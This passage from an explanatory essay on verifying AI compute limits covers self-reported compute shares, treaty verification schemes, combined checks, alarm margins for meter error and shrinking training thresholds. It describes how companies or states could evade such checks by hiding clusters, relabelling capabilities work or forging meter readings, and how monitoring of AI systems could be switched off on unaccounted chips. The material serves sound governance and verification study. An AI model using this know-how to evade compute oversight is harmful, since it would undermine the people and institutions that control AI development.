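Dean and Larsen don't think their basic version is good enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They single out the dangers that a company could obtain compute from outside or class capabilities work as something else. They argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure, but this is an estimate for a system that nobody has built.

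What a 6 per cent error would mean depends on the rule. If it is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15 per cent for capabilities research could really be using 21 per cent. A model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of the effect. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains it, progress in AI software is proportional to

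labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With labour unchanged, cutting research's share of compute from 66 to 15 per cent would slow progress to 51 per cent of its former rate. If the true share were 21 per cent, progress would run at 60 per cent of its former rate. Cheating would therefore reduce the slowdown from 49 to 40 per cent.

The same error would ruin a limit on training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s in 2025. Six per cent of that is 102,000 chips. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, over a year they could execute

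102,000 × (3.15 × 10^7 s) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations,

or about 13 times California's threshold. An audit could therefore confirm that a company had moved most of its compute away from research and still miss a very large training run.

Anthropic has published the nearest thing to such a disclosure. It estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Research driven by AI systems took about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The invented company in the table devotes 4 of its roughly 68 points of research compute to work that doesn't improve capabilities, which is also about 6 per cent, though the categories aren't identical.

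Anthropic's percentages are shares of research compute only, so they don't show how much of the company's total compute went to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its products. If Anthropic did the same, safety work would have taken about 3 per cent of its total compute. A single week can also easily be unrepresentative, by accident or on purpose.

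According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the overall effort. Anthropic nevertheless calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). That claim concerns what outsiders could verify, and the July figures remain a self-declaration until the independent evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit have examined the records.

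False disclosures would do the most damage where companies slow down because their competitors say they have done so. If one company lied, the honest ones would lose their position, and if anyone discovered the lie, the whole arrangement could end. Voluntary figures are still worth publishing now, while companies have less to gain from falsifying them, because auditors need practice on mostly honest records.

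### Why rivals need more than declarations

A treaty between rival states faces more pressure than a disclosure law or a company's promise. The state that supplies the count may itself be cheating, and a party that suspects the others may cheat first to avoid falling behind. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, states that self-reporting does not replace external oversight, which can include audits, software records, hardware checks and protection for whistleblowers.

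*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes conditions that make cheating easier. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms quickly reduce the compute a model needs, and that intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions. The paper concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

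Checks on a state's compliance can be unilateral, such as satellite images and espionage, or cooperative, in which the inspected state helps to prove its own compliance. Unilateral checks can reveal the broad outline of a programme, such as large investments in chips or power stations, but they can't reliably show what a data centre is computing. An intelligence agency may therefore find an undeclared cluster, but it will rarely be able to correct the operation count of a declared one.

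Published schemes differ mainly in what states should rely on before better tools exist. One is in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 forum post by David (in Somerville), who is not an expert and drew on recent research.

| Scheme | Where it starts | What it adds later |
|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Self-reports and cryptographic records | Checks built into chips |
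| Harack and colleagues | Satellites and intelligence, for the broad outline | Verification devices in data centres, and a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected |
| David (in Somerville) | Data centres shut down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it | Checks on workloads, which would let the data centres reopen |

The UN brief proposes starting with a modest check on large training runs. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check the notification before granting access. This makes sense among states that broadly trust each other's companies, but it is clearly weaker between rivals, because the provider may answer to the same government as the developer. The brief also warns that developers could rent capacity in a country outside the arrangement.

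David's version doesn't require counting operations, because an inspector only has to check that a data centre has no power. But cutting the power also stops everything else the data centre does, including medical and commercial work. On this view, better meters would make a treaty less disruptive, because states could permit harmless computing and still detect the forbidden kind.

Nobody knows how soon hardware checks between states will be possible. The UN brief reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Existing data centres could be fitted with tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors sooner, but these would not show what the chips were computing.

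### Combining checks that can each fail

Harack and colleagues expect states to combine imperfect tools so that each covers another's weakness. The arithmetic is encouraging if the tools fail independently. Suppose a register of chips has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden cluster, a whistleblower 30 per cent and foreign intelligence 40 per cent. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

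1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 79 per cent.

In practice, all three may fail together, for example if a state puts its cluster on a closed military base, makes the chips in its own factories and employs a small, carefully chosen staff. Combining tools also helps only when they cover the same route. A satellite doesn't make a counter more accurate, and even a perfect counter on declared chips doesn't help find undeclared ones.

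A register of chips supports the operation count most directly. According to the UN brief, TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a register could cover most new chips. It would cover fewer if a rival state expanded its own production.

Whistleblowers can report what no instrument measures, such as an order to relabel training as customer service. According to the UN brief, protected employees could also confirm that their employer's claims are true, which matters to honest states. But a state that punishes informers can suppress both kinds of testimony.

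Intelligence is useful because the inspected state doesn't control it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. It also recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, where the cooperative tools could be tested. However, a government may be unwilling to reveal its intelligence source, and other parties may not believe an accusation whose source is secret.

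Declarations still have a place in such a system, but a treaty would treat them as claims that need independent evidence. They commit a state to a specific account that inspectors can contradict, and they tell a monitor what to expect. Kimpson found that declared work and an outside current sensor together exposed hidden training on a single chip, unless the operator had corrupted the reference recording.

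### Setting the alarm below the limit

If a meter can read too low, a verifier has to act before the reading reaches the agreed limit. Let L be the limit and u the largest share of the true count that the meter can miss. A run of exactly L operations may then appear as L(1 − u), so the verifier has to act on any reading at or above

L(1 − u).

The two-GPU experiment produced an estimate 41 per cent too low. With u = 0.41 and a limit of 10^26, the alarm has to sound at

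10^26 × (1 − 0.41) = 5.9 × 10^25 operations.

The same formula shows how quickly poor measurement uses up the allowance.

| What the count can miss | u | Reading that must trigger action under a 10^26 limit |
|---|---|---|
| The largest error the EU permits in an estimate | 0.23 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| The worst disguise in the two-GPU experiment | 0.41 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Nine-tenths of the work | 0.90 | 10^25 |
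| Everything, because the operator can forge the reading | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, u is 0.23 rather than 0.30 because the EU measures its 30 per cent from the reported figure. The true total may be 1.3 times that figure, and 1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23.

Because of the margin, a developer that trains with 7 × 10^25 operations and has an accurate meter would set off an alarm with u at 0.41, even though it has broken no rule. To avoid alarms, it would have to leave 41 per cent of its allowance unused, equivalent to four to five months of growth at fourfold a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer check, such as re-running part of the work, before anyone alleges a violation. If states also halve the limit for declared chips to allow for possible hidden ones, the alarm threshold falls to about 3 × 10^25.

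A disclosure law can easily tolerate such a margin of error, since a false alarm leads only to a letter asking for records. Under a treaty, each alarm sends inspectors into a sensitive building, and a state that is inspected often may conclude that the inspections are a cover for spying.

The choice of u matters more than the arithmetic, and 41 per cent is not an upper limit. A power meter alone would need an even larger margin, because β, the share of an A100's capacity that could go to hidden work, was above 1 in the basic case. When an operator can forge readings freely, no margin helps, because even a reading of zero is consistent with a violation. The calculation is useful only if something outside the operator's control limits u.

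### If capable models need fewer operations

This effort may be misdirected if developers can build dangerous models with less and less compute. Suppose the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. On 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, the training run would shrink from 293 days to 33. A limit would have to fall equally fast to keep covering that model.

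Better algorithms thus make an old threshold obsolete. They also make violations easier to hide, because a smaller run fits into a smaller undeclared cluster or a smaller error in the count. A meter that misses 6 per cent of a big company's work is poor protection today against a run of 10^26 operations, and it would be worse against one of 10^25.

Lifland replies that records of compute use help enforce many rules that contain no threshold. For example, to enforce a required delay before a company may use a new model internally, an auditor would have to confirm that no internal job ran the restricted model, that the company wasn't doing its research through the version sold to customers, and that all its chips were accounted for. Rules that require companies to monitor their AI systems also depend on accounting for every chip, since a company could switch the monitoring off on chips the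 auditor doesn't know about.

Lifland also argues against controlling training runs alone. If research continues while large runs are on hold, companies accumulate unused improvements, and the next permitted run may bring a sudden jump in capability. Rivals could steal the improvements in the meantime. Limiting research compute would slow the improvements themselves. Tadepalli supports this approach with evidence from Anthropic, arguing that growth in research compute explains much of the company's recent acceleration and that AI contributed less than half of it, not the 80 per cent METR estimated.

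Inspectors could also use records to decide where to look. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether AI systems are using those jobs for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would go further and legally require certain allocations of compute.

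This reply makes a stronger case for records than for counting operations. Enforcing a limit on the share of compute used for research requires a complete list of chips, honestly reported chip-hours and a correct description of each job. Whether the chips ran at 38 or 43 per cent of peak speed hardly matters. Governments that expect thresholds to become less useful would gain more from chip registers, preserved logs and trained auditors than from a more precise operation counter.

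Efficient research could weaken allocation rules too. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which is reasonable while important experiments need a lot of it. If a small team could make large advances on a few hundred chips, a company could comply with a 15 per cent cap and barely slow its progress. Greenblatt's formula implies that companies can't yet do this, because halving research compute cuts progress by about 27 per cent, but the exponent behind that figure is an estimate.
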